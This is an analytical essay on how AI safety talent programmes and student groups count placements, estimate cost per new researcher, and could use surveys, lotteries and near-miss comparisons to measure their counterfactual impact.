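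That leaves 105 people who had entered the field since applying. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in the 20, and says it helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do more in them.

The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. The cost per person depends on whom one counts.

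| Whom the cost is divided among | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| Those who weren't doing so when they applied | 105 | £1,430 |
| Those whom BlueDot credits to the course | 20 | £7,500 |

The last row is closest to what a funder needs to know, but £7,500 is probably too low. In the body of its study, BlueDot says that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion it credits the course with all 20. If the true number was 15, each one cost £10,000. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022 and made AI a much more obvious career choice, so some people who had no such plans in January might have entered the field anyway.

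On the other hand, dividing by 20 assumes the course did nothing for the other 85. If it got each of them into the field six months earlier, it would have added about 42 years of work, slightly more than the 20 credited people could have done in the two years before the study. BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time the course saved, so nobody can include this benefit with any confidence.

The count could be too low or too high. BlueDot could easily miss someone in a government job with no public profile, while someone who blogs about alignment might look more committed than they are. BlueDot doesn't say how many people answered its survey or how it decided doubtful cases. It also had poor attendance records in 2022, so the 342 may include people who accepted a place and then hardly took part.

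### AI Safety Camp

The organisers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research $10,000 to study the camp's effects. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. They looked at publications instead of jobs because the camp introduces people to research. They found 21 people who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects or any follow-up work.

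Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and would probably have published anyway. Removing them left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. This test is stricter than BlueDot's count of everyone who entered the field. But it leaves out anyone who went into engineering, policy or management and never published, and may exclude experienced AI researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety.

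Holton and Yagudin also surveyed people from every camp and received 24 replies. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton gave a 70% probability that 5 to 10% of participants would become researchers because of the camp if it continued unchanged.

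Holton and Yagudin calculated a cost by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000. The last row of the table uses the same budgets with the 1.6% rate, a calculation Holton and Yagudin did not make.

| Share of participants who become researchers | Cost for each on $60,000 a year | Cost for each on $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
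| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The assessment's summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000. The full calculation ranges from $6,000 to $60,000, so the summary makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. The figures also combine the success rate of past camps with the budget of future ones. The fourth camp had 32 participants besides its research leads, and a camp with 100 may not have the same success rate.

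Arb Research had close ties to the camp. Both its directors had attended, and they and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft of the assessment. Holton, who led the investigation independently, gives one of the directors, Gavin Leech, as an example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. But the assessment discloses all this and includes unfavourable results, such as the 1.6%. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and was surprised to find several clear cases. The counts are fairly trustworthy, but the 5 to 10% is a judgement, and another evaluator could reasonably choose a different figure.

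### What counts as a placement

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is the only ordinary student group covered here that has published a count. It says that more than 15 members have been "placed in paid fellowships & full-time roles" since its previous update. The destinations it lists include METR, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But most of the others are fellowships, such as MATS, Astra, ERA, Pivotal and Horizon, and the list also includes many SPAR projects and at least one grant from Coefficient Giving.

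Getting into MATS is an achievement for a student, and a student group can reasonably count it, but it isn't a permanent job. Georgia Tech's group doesn't say how many of the 15 have permanent jobs. Reporting fellowships and jobs separately, and updating the job count a year later, would be more useful.

Kairos's count of about 80 past participants is stricter, including only those in full-time roles at organisations that meet its own standard. An AI agent searched for everyone in Kairos's records, and staff then checked each person it had found. This check should remove most people counted by mistake, but it doesn't add those the agent missed, so Kairos is probably right to call the number conservative. Kairos hasn't listed the organisations that qualify, so outsiders can't apply the same test to another programme.

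In 2024, MATS staff surveyed alumni of its first four intakes, who classified their own work. MATS reported that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, made up of 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be a well-funded year on a promising project or something a person does while looking for a job. One alumnus had applied for AI safety positions "for years" and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

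One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. MATS later listed three alumni in that category, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and someone with that job could just as easily have chosen alignment. The third was working on start-ups intended to improve AI safety, and it isn't obvious that this person belongs in the category.

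### Out of how many people

Kairos reports that 80 people were placed but not how many took part, so the share placed is unknown. SPAR and Pathfinder together had more than 370 participants in autumn 2025 alone. If 1,000 different people have taken part, 8% were placed. The count of 80 also combines SPAR with support for student groups, so it doesn't show how many of the people placed came through the groups.

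The Georgia Tech group admitted 169 people to its courses in 2025-26 and has 50 to 100 active members. Fifteen placements would be 9% of the people admitted, or 15% to 30% of active members. Neither percentage is the true placement rate, because some of those placed joined in earlier years and many of the people admitted in 2025-26 haven't had time to find a placement. To measure it, the group would have to follow everyone who started in a particular term, including those who left after two weeks.

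Leaving out dropouts can make a programme look much better. BlueDot's study of its 2022 course covered everyone it had offered a place. BlueDot now claims that a quarter of graduates find impactful roles within six months. This claim counts only graduates, covers a much shorter period than the study, and may include a broader range of jobs. Comparing the two results therefore can't show whether BlueDot's courses have become better or worse at getting people into the field.

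People with good news are also more likely to answer surveys. The 72 people who replied to MATS were 46% of its approximately 157 alumni, and about 56 of them (78%) were working on alignment. If none of the other 85 were, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be working on alignment as those who did, the share would be about 57%, still high but well below the published 78%.

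MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies, and could analyse 106 of them by intake. In *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. MATS doesn't report a response rate.

The results are also hard to interpret. Across all intakes, about 95% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. Most people must therefore be in both categories, perhaps because MATS counts companies like Anthropic as safety organisations. According to the text, 50 to 80% or more work at AI safety organisations, but in the table the figure is at least 83% for every intake. Until MATS explains how it sorted employers, its older 2024 survey is the better guide to where alumni go.

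ML4Good dealt with several of these problems in an impact assessment it published in 2026. The assessment gives the response rate for the alumni survey, adjusts for people who didn't answer, and reports a cost per outcome that includes all of ML4Good's costs. ML4Good also chose its measures of success before sending the survey, which prevents an organisation from picking the most flattering definition after seeing the answers. It has no comparison group yet, but intends to add one for its next cohort.

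A student group can do much of this with a spreadsheet. It should list everyone admitted in one term and decide in advance what counts as a placement and when to check, perhaps 18 months later. Two people should then look everyone up separately and compare their answers. Suppose the group admitted 60 people, found 40 of them and confirmed that six had jobs in the field. It should report six out of 60, or 10%, and say that it couldn't find 20 people. Counting only the 40 it found would give 15%, which would be accurate for the whole group only if the other 20 had found jobs in the field at the same rate.

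The published figures look like this side by side:

| Programme | Kind | Placements reported | Cost for each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | Online course | 123 of 342 offered places, 18 of them already in the field | £1,430 per entrant, or £7,500 per person credited | BlueDot |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time research programme | 8 of 101 plausibly became safety researchers | $6,000 to $60,000 | Holton and Yagudin |
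| MATS, first four intakes | Full-time research fellowship | 78% of the 72 who replied work on alignment | None given | MATS |
| SPAR and Pathfinder, among others | Research fellowship and support for student groups | About 80, total unknown | None given | Kairos |
| Georgia Tech's group | Student group | More than 15, including fellowships | None given | Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative |

Only the last row is about a student group alone, and it has neither a matching total nor a cost. MATS's figures are weak evidence of what a student group can achieve, because MATS selects people who are often already capable researchers. A group whose best members go on to MATS can fairly claim to have helped them, but it shouldn't expect its other members to do as well as MATS alumni.

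### What the cost leaves out

BlueDot doesn't explain what its £440 per student covers. The figure can't include the participants' own time, which could easily be worth as much as the money BlueDot spent. If each of the 342 people spent 30 hours on the course and their time was worth £15 an hour, that would add about £154,000. The figure would also leave out any hours that facilitators volunteered.

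Unpaid work matters even more in a student group. Georgia Tech's group hasn't published its spending, but if it received an even share of Kairos's money for student groups, it would get a little under $50,000 a year, and fifteen placements in a year would cost about $3,200 each. If its ten board members each worked ten hours a week for 30 weeks, their time would be worth $60,000 at $20 an hour, more than the grant. Including that time would raise the cost to about $7,200 per placement. A funder deciding whether to give the group another grant can reasonably use the lower figure, but a student deciding whether to spend two years running a group should consider the higher one.

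Some programmes do include staff pay in their cost figures. Future Academy, a fellowship that wasn't only about AI, cost $229,726 including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow. It also reports a cost of roughly $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". That is no higher than the cost per fellow, and few programmes change every participant's career, so this unit can't mean the same as a person placed in a job. The figure therefore isn't comparable with BlueDot's £7,500.

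An evaluation of a single programme also leaves out what other programmes spent on the same person. One researcher who commented on the assessment of AI Safety Camp had left his job and spent four months studying, taking the AI Safety Fundamentals course and working on a camp project. He then did two rounds of MATS and got a grant for independent research. One of the camp's organisers replied that he would add the story to the camp's records.

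Three programmes can rightly claim to have helped this researcher. A funder that pays for all three should count him once and add up what the programmes spent on him. This method may show that an introductory course is a small part of the cost of a new researcher, and that most of the money goes to later training and stipends.

Salaries are a further cost. Holton and Yagudin compare producing a new researcher with funding an existing one for a year, which costs about $80,000. For this comparison they put the cost of producing a researcher at about $40,000, which is above the range in their own summary. They tentatively favour producing new researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS called the comparison a false equivalence, because a field can't have established researchers without training new ones. He thought the field lacked mentors more than money.

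Kidd is right that the two sums buy different things. The $80,000 pays for a year of research, while the $40,000 pays for someone who is ready to do research and now needs a salary. If a university or company pays that salary, the original funder gets the research for free, as Holton and Yagudin point out. If the researcher applies to the same funder instead, that funder pays $120,000 in total for the training and the first year of research.

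These costs give a rough way to judge whether a grant is likely to be worthwhile. Open Philanthropy gave ML4Good £709,496 over two years for its bootcamps, according to the foundation Good Ventures. To match BlueDot's £7,500 per person, the bootcamps would have to bring in about 95 people who would not otherwise have entered the field. At around 20 people per bootcamp, this would take nearly five bootcamps even if every participant changed careers because of them. Carolina Oliveira, a former ML4Good staff member, recalled in an interview that its founder chose bootcamps after also trying hackathons, online courses and talks, and found them the most cost-effective way to get people to commit full-time. He may be right, but a bootcamp costs much more per person than an online course, so it has to change the careers of a larger share of its participants to be as cost-effective.

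The same exercise is harder for Kairos. If it spent all of its new $50 million on placements at $60,000 each, the highest of Holton and Yagudin's estimates for AI Safety Camp, it would need about 830 placements in two years. That is more than ten times the number it has found so far. This isn't a fair target, because much of the grant is for other things, such as starting new organisations. But Kairos should probably publish its spending on each programme, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the programmes that produce careers are getting cheaper or more expensive as they grow.

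### Counting research instead of people

A cost per placement counts everyone placed as equally valuable, whether they stay in the field for 30 years or leave after one, and whether they lead a research team or do work of little use. In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model meant to account for these differences. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the height of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resistant to deliberately misleading inputs).

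For each participant, the model starts with the chance of becoming a researcher and a weight for the type of job. A professor counts as ten research scientists, while an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. The model multiplies these by the person's expected ability. Then, for each of the next 60 years, it multiplies the hours they work, the relevance of their topic, their productivity, the chance that they are still working in AI and a discount for delay. It adds up the yearly results, repeats the calculation for a world without the programme, and takes the difference.

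The simplest example in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do start in two years and work for 58 years. Without the programme, they would research something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years of safety research, and the ten add 11.6, or 58 research years per million dollars. This leaves out differences in ability and productivity, the chance that people leave AI and any discount for research done later.

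The full model includes a hypothetical student group at a top university, based on those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The group costs $350,000 and produces 50 research years, or 140 per million dollars. Small stipends for undergraduates who already have a research opportunity produce 340 per million. A summer course in machine learning safety produces 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for high school students, produces 4.7.

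These numbers depend heavily on how much the model discounts future research. Each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%, so a year of work done ten years from now is worth about 11% as much as one done today. This affects students most, because most of their research lies years ahead. The student group scored 2,800 per million dollars before the adjustments for waiting, productivity and people leaving the field, and 140 after them. The group ranks first of the four student programmes if the discount is very high, because it includes doctoral students who will soon be doing research, and ties for last if the discount is very low.

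The relevance of a research topic matters even more. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, switching between two plausible views about which topics are useful could change the result a thousandfold. The model also counts one year of a talented scientist's work as 84 research years, because it assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant. This understandably confused one reader. The 50 years credited to the student group are also weighted in this way, so they don't correspond to 50 years of anyone's working life.

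None of the results come from following students into careers. The Center for AI Safety based the inputs on its staff's judgement and on surveys of people who run such programmes, and it calls most of these inputs first-pass guesses. A reader asked which numbers came from evidence about the programmes and which from the Center's own views, but got no answer in the discussion. The modelled group spends about seven times what an ordinary group would get if Kairos split its money evenly, so an organiser with a $5,000 budget can't use the modelled group's score to predict anything about their own group.

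The model is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the comments on the AI Safety Camp assessment, Holton tried converting his results into the Center for AI Safety's unit. Assuming ten research years and a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, he got 333 units per million dollars, which made the camp look better than the modelled student group. Joel Becker, another commenter, pointed out that with a 20% discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of work today, and that an engineer counts in the model as a tenth of a scientist. Holton later cut his figure to 75 and added that it would halve if new researchers took three years to get started.

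## Asking people in the field what brought them there

In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people who were already doing work it valued, or seemed likely to, what had brought them there. Alumni surveys, by contrast, start with a programme's participants and ask what they did afterwards. Open Philanthropy's respondents could name a book, a friend or a programme that had kept no records, so their answers allow a rough comparison between student groups and other possible influences.

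### Whom the funder asked in 2020

Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the 2020 survey concerned work meant to benefit the long-term future. Respondents worked on AI, biosecurity, policy or the growth of effective altruism, and many hadn't settled on a field, so the results cover more than AI safety.

The survey was by invitation only. Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel asked advisers in each field to recommend people with promising careers, preferably people the advisers had become aware of since mid-2017. As a guide, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. About 90% of them (217) replied, a high rate for a questionnaire that probably took three hours.

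A high response rate doesn't correct for how the funder chose the 242. The funder mostly wanted people who knew effective altruism or related ideas well enough, or had close enough ties to someone in that community, that detailed questions about it wouldn't seem strange. Someone who had reached biosecurity through an ordinary doctorate, without encountering the movement, was unlikely to be invited. The movement's groups, writers and organisations did well, as one would expect from such a sample. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that respondents rated.

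### How student groups ranked

Respondents first described what had shaped their lives since their early teens. They then picked the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. At least half of their 867 answers had no clear link to effective altruism, such as a supportive family.

Respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places only after this. An item earned one point if it had helped a respondent slightly, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot. It lost the same number of points if it had hindered them to the same degree. Respondents also chose the three items that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy calculated a second version of each result, giving more weight to people whose careers it thought most valuable.

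Showing people the list changed the ranking. In the weighted results, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents answered unprompted, and fourth or seventh after they saw the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore that last result, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited the funder with what its grantees did. He suspects that when asked whether an organisation helped them, people sometimes say whether they like it instead. Of 50 respondents he checked closely, about a fifth contradicted their earlier answers.

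The unprompted ranking flatters groups in another way. Local and student groups counted as a single item, although respondents mentioned 66 different ones, while each author and organisation competed alone. Groups look much less dominant when Rose adds up the credit by category:

| Kind of influence | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share when particular people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
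| Conversations with particular people | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | about 10% |

The last column is based only on the question about the top four influences. It may also understate the influence of groups, because someone who names a friend may have met that friend through a group.

In Open Philanthropy's survey, someone the respondent knew also played a part in 36% of first encounters with effective altruism or related ideas. Respondents were typically 20 at the time, and no one person had introduced more than two of them. There is no sign in the survey that the field depends on a few gifted recruiters, and a group could take this as a reason to ask its members to bring a friend.

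### Four universities

Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that university groups received 64% of the points that went to groups (76% when weighted). Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44% (53% when weighted). These groups had had more time to influence people than many others, some of which started in 2016 or later.

Groups at top-ranked universities had more chances to earn points, because 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 such universities. The results therefore don't show that a group at a famous university does more good. Counting only undergraduate degrees, the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in a broader survey of effective altruists the year before. According to Rose, the main differences between the two sets of respondents were the funder's selectivity, whom it happened to know and its focus on the long-term future.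 The gap may therefore come from how the funder chose people.

The groups at the other 11 top universities, including MIT, shared only 12% of the unweighted points, and Rose thought a group at MIT might be able to do much more. Yet MIT's undergraduates were about twice as likely to end up in the survey as those at Oxford or Cambridge. Harvard and Stanford, which also had influential groups, had rates similar to Oxford's and Cambridge's. Only about 15 respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, and some of them may have gone to Harvard's groups nearby. Still, a university can evidently produce many such people without a strong group of its own, perhaps because of whom it admits and what they study.

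A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that this was how it had influenced them. Their answers are evidence about the effects of organising a group, which is a very different experience from that of a student who attends six weekly discussions and leaves.

### The 2023 survey

Supporters of student groups now cite the later survey more often. To argue for new groups, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative says that involvement in a university group was the most common career influence among people working on catastrophic risks. Bergal's original figures, published in 2026, support this, but university groups led by a modest margin.

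The funder asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path. They included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers, so not all of them were yet doing the work. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
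| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Three-quarters of respondents did not name a university group. As in 2020, the survey counts all the groups as one item but each writer separately. Sixteen more respondents named a group than named 80,000 Hours. Bergal says the funder assembled the sample in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. People also gave answers such as "my partner", but the published table covers only programmes, organisations and writers, so it doesn't show how groups compare with friends or family.

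The figure of 25% is also weak evidence about AI safety groups in particular. Bergal says the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. In mid-2022, one organiser counted only 16 universities with substantial AI safety activities. So many of the groups respondents had in mind must have been effective altruism groups, which introduced students to several problems and let them choose. An AI safety group that runs a technical course may do better or worse.

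Only five people named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the forerunner of BlueDot's present courses. That is far fewer than the 123 people from BlueDot's 2022 course whom BlueDot later found working on AI safety, but BlueDot credits the course with bringing in only 20 of them, and many would have been too new to the field for the funder to find in 2023. MATS was also very new then, so its six mentions are a poor measure of its influence today.

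Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. She warns that respondents may have been thinking of such programmes because the funder was asking, and says her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data. Others tend to repeat the number without these caveats. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field cited a field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. It doesn't mention how the funder found the respondents, or that 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer.

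### Why 25% or 40% says little alone

Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out everyone who never entered it. Suppose 1,000 students are equally interested in AI risk, 100 of them end up working on it, and 40 of those 100 had been in a student group. This would suggest that the groups helped people enter the field only if fewer than 40% of the other 900 had been in one too.

If 30% of the 900 had also been in a group, then 310 of the 1,000 students were members, and 13% of them entered the field. Among the 690 who had never joined, 8.7% did. At that lower rate, about 27 of the members would have entered anyway, so the groups added about 13 people. This assumes that members and non-members were otherwise alike. The same 40% can mean very different things:

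| Share of the 900 who had been in a group | Workers the groups added |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 31 |
| 30% | about 13 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | about -18 |

In the last row, groups deterred more potential workers than they brought in, yet 40% of the people in the field could still recall being members.

The funder's respondents reported both their membership and which influences had mattered to them. Their judgments are some evidence of the groups' effects, and better evidence than a count of former members. In 2020, for example, 155 of the 217 respondents had had some contact with a local group, but far fewer put one among their top four influences. However, none of them could know what they would have done if they had never found the group.

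Rose acknowledges that his survey consists mainly of success stories. People whom a group had put off completely would not have been in the sample, although people who were only partly put off might have been. Negative answers made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 items, but this is hard to interpret, because a group that brought in ten people and alienated 50 could score as well as one that brought in ten and alienated nobody. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who don't get involved are hard to survey. A student group could find these people more easily than a funder could, since it has the email addresses of everyone who came to the first dinner and didn't return.

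Interviews with successful researchers have the same weakness. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* found that everyone interviewed had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science. The article warns that the interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias matters. A student can't tell from this how much a computer science degree would help without knowing how many people with the same degrees tried and failed.

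### Memory and shared credit

People also have trouble judging their younger selves. Open Philanthropy asked its 2020 respondents how old they should ideally have been when they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas. The average answer was 16, about four years younger than most had been, and three people said at birth. Rose suggests that respondents may have wanted to look like ideal effective altruists, or remembered their earlier beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. He still took the answers as a meaningful sign that outreach in high schools was promising. That seems generous, because people who now hold a belief can easily imagine that they would have welcomed it at 16.

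Memorable moments probably get too much credit as well. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research told Bergal that a conversation with Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub, at a student retreat, was probably decisive in getting him his job. He may be right, but a conversation like that is easier to remember than the weeks of reading that made it possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was in his first week of university in 2015 when someone handed him *Superintelligence*. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he mentioned grants, MATS, the funders who backed Apollo and people who already took AI safety seriously, but not the book. If the book started him thinking, a survey of this kind gives no credit to the person who handed it to him.

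Most careers have several causes. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, read a novel at 14 that led him to the online forum LessWrong. He later attended a summer camp, made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group, had a call with 80,000 Hours and did three internships before Anthropic hired him. A list of four influences would omit some of these.

An influence that belongs in someone's top four may still only have saved them time. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, says a grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his career, but that he would probably have entered AI governance eventually. A group that surveys former members could therefore ask both whether it mattered and how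 much later they would have started without it. The answers would still be guesses, but they would distinguish people who would never have entered the field from those who would have entered it six months later.

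## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

Comparing participants with similar, rejected applicants to the same programme would give better evidence of its effects than former members' guesses. Selective programmes reject thousands of such people every year and keep their scores and email addresses. But an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else.

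### What the programmes had published

The auditor was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. They used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the auditor looked for | Programmes that had published it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A cost per outcome that includes all costs | 1 |
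| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the main figure | 2 |

Most of the 17 were fellowships, such as MATS, Astra and Horizon. The list also included BlueDot Impact's courses and Kairos's Pathfinder, but no student groups.

Some of the programs that reported the highest placement rates explained them the least. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reported a placement rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report.

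When programmes discuss their counterfactual effect at all, they rely on participants' opinions. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with the much weaker answer "possibly". In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. Some probably would have, but people who are willing to work unpaid still need to find a mentor.

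In response to the audit, ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that MATS was also updating its analysis. Programmes may therefore have more evidence about their effects than they have published.

### Lotteries, cut-offs and near misses

The most reliable comparison comes from admitting some people at random. A fellowship with 100 places could give 70 to its clear favourites and draw the other 30 from 60 applicants it considers about equally good. The 30 who got in would differ from the 30 who didn't only by chance, so a large difference between them later would probably be due to the fellowship. The analysis has to include everyone who won a place in the draw, even those who dropped out. Otherwise it would compare the most committed winners with a mixture of committed and uncommitted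 applicants who lost the draw.

Regression discontinuity compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it, so it doesn't require a lottery. Suppose a programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 70. Eighteen months later, the share working in AI safety is plotted against the application score. The share will probably rise with the score on both sides of the cut-off, because stronger applicants are more likely to enter the field anyway. If it climbs smoothly to 30% just below 70 and then jumps to 45% just above, the estimated effect is the jump of 15 percentage points. This works only if the score decided who got in. If staff moved applicants they favoured above the cut-off, those applicants could account for the jump.

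A plain near-miss comparison is even simpler, because it compares the last people admitted with the first people rejected without modelling how outcomes vary with the score. The people admitted were probably slightly stronger on average, so this method would slightly overstate the programme's effect. The bias should be small if early ratings are as unreliable as the ones described earlier. MATS could use the applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list, about 63 people, as the comparison group. Its mentors rank applicants separately, so the fairest comparison would be between people on the same mentor's list.

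The auditor recommends starting with past applicants. A programme would take their scores from its records and find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Much of this information is on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, and Talent Commons could eventually supply more. But applicants gave their details to be considered for a place, so the auditor says a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should not report any individual's results. Future application forms could ask for permission.

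One commenter on the audit pointed out that a programme could also analyse its data privately and publish the results only if they looked good. To prevent this, the auditor wants programmes to publish their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Ideally, the people checking applicants' careers wouldn't know who had been admitted.

### What similar studies have found

Researchers who study science funding have for years compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt did this for an early-career grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the applicants just above the threshold went on to collect more than twice as much funding as those just below it. This was partly because the winners had more resources for applying again and partly because the losers stopped competing.

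However, a grant can benefit a person without leading them to do more research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, also found that winners brought in more research income later. It found no other difference in academic output overall, although women who won had more citations and influence than women who didn't. A fellowship on AI risk could help its alumni win another fellowship without adding much to the field's research.

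Being rejected can also change what people do. *Early-career setback and future career impact* says that a setback may discourage people or drive out the less determined, but may also teach those who stay something useful or make them work harder. A near-miss comparison therefore measures the effect of being accepted rather than rejected, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the programme existing. If rejection drives people away, the programme will look more useful than it is.

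Rejected applicants may also get similar help elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends rejection letters that direct people to other opportunities, which is good for applicants but makes the comparison harder. Someone rejected by MATS may join Astra instead. If both fellowships work equally well, comparing that person with a MATS fellow would show no effect.

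The closest study of an event is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), about an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees around the time of the conference and again about six months later, and compared how much each group had changed. Seventy-eight people answered both surveys, 38 of them attendees. They asked about attitudes and past behaviour, such as how many events people had been to and when they had last applied for a job in the movement, and avoided asking whether the conference had helped them.

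Fodor and Tidmarsh compared how the groups changed on 20 numerical measures and found only one significant difference, which they don't think is real. Donations fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees and rose by A$43 among attendees. But some people donate once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year in June, so their donation was included in the first survey but not the second. Excluding three such donors reduced the gap from A$1,306 to A$341, and it was no longer significant.

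Attendees also had more friends in the movement from the start, with an average of 12.9 compared with 4.9 for the others. Comparing changes in answers instead of final answers helps account for this difference, but people who start in different positions may also change at different rates.

The study was too small to show that the conference had no effect. A commenter calculated that it had a 23% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 points on the scales it used, and that raising this chance to 80% would have taken about 200 people in each group. A change of 0.2 points could mean that one person in five moved up a level, for example from reading an article on the movement's forum every few weeks to reading one every few days. The conference's support team replied that the event was mainly meant to help people find jobs and collaborators, and that they believed a few people accounted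 for much of the benefit. Even so, the result gives organisers reason to doubt that most people leave a weekend event with lasting new habits.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work benefiting animals, has also run two randomised trials of careers advice, described in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. One tested a nine-week online course and the other a careers call of about an hour, both similar to what student groups offer. The charity invited half of the applicants to take part and sent the other half an email apologising that it couldn't help them.

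| | Online course | One-to-one call |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 321 | 134 |
| Invited at random | 161 | 68 |
| Took part | 120 did at least a tenth of it, 42 finished | 62 had a call |
| Staff time to set up and run | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |

Animal Advocacy Careers surveyed both halves six months later and found tentative signs that both services had changed people's career plans or behaviour, but not their attitudes. The main weakness was that fewer people answered in the groups that had received nothing. Those who answered may have been unusually keen, and the services may have affected who replied. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

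The charity also checked people's LinkedIn profiles about 7 to 13 months after they applied, which doesn't depend on survey responses. It considered the results promising, though judging the roles was subjective and most people had had little time to change jobs. These trials don't settle whether such services change careers, but they show that a small charity can randomise who gets a course or careers calls.

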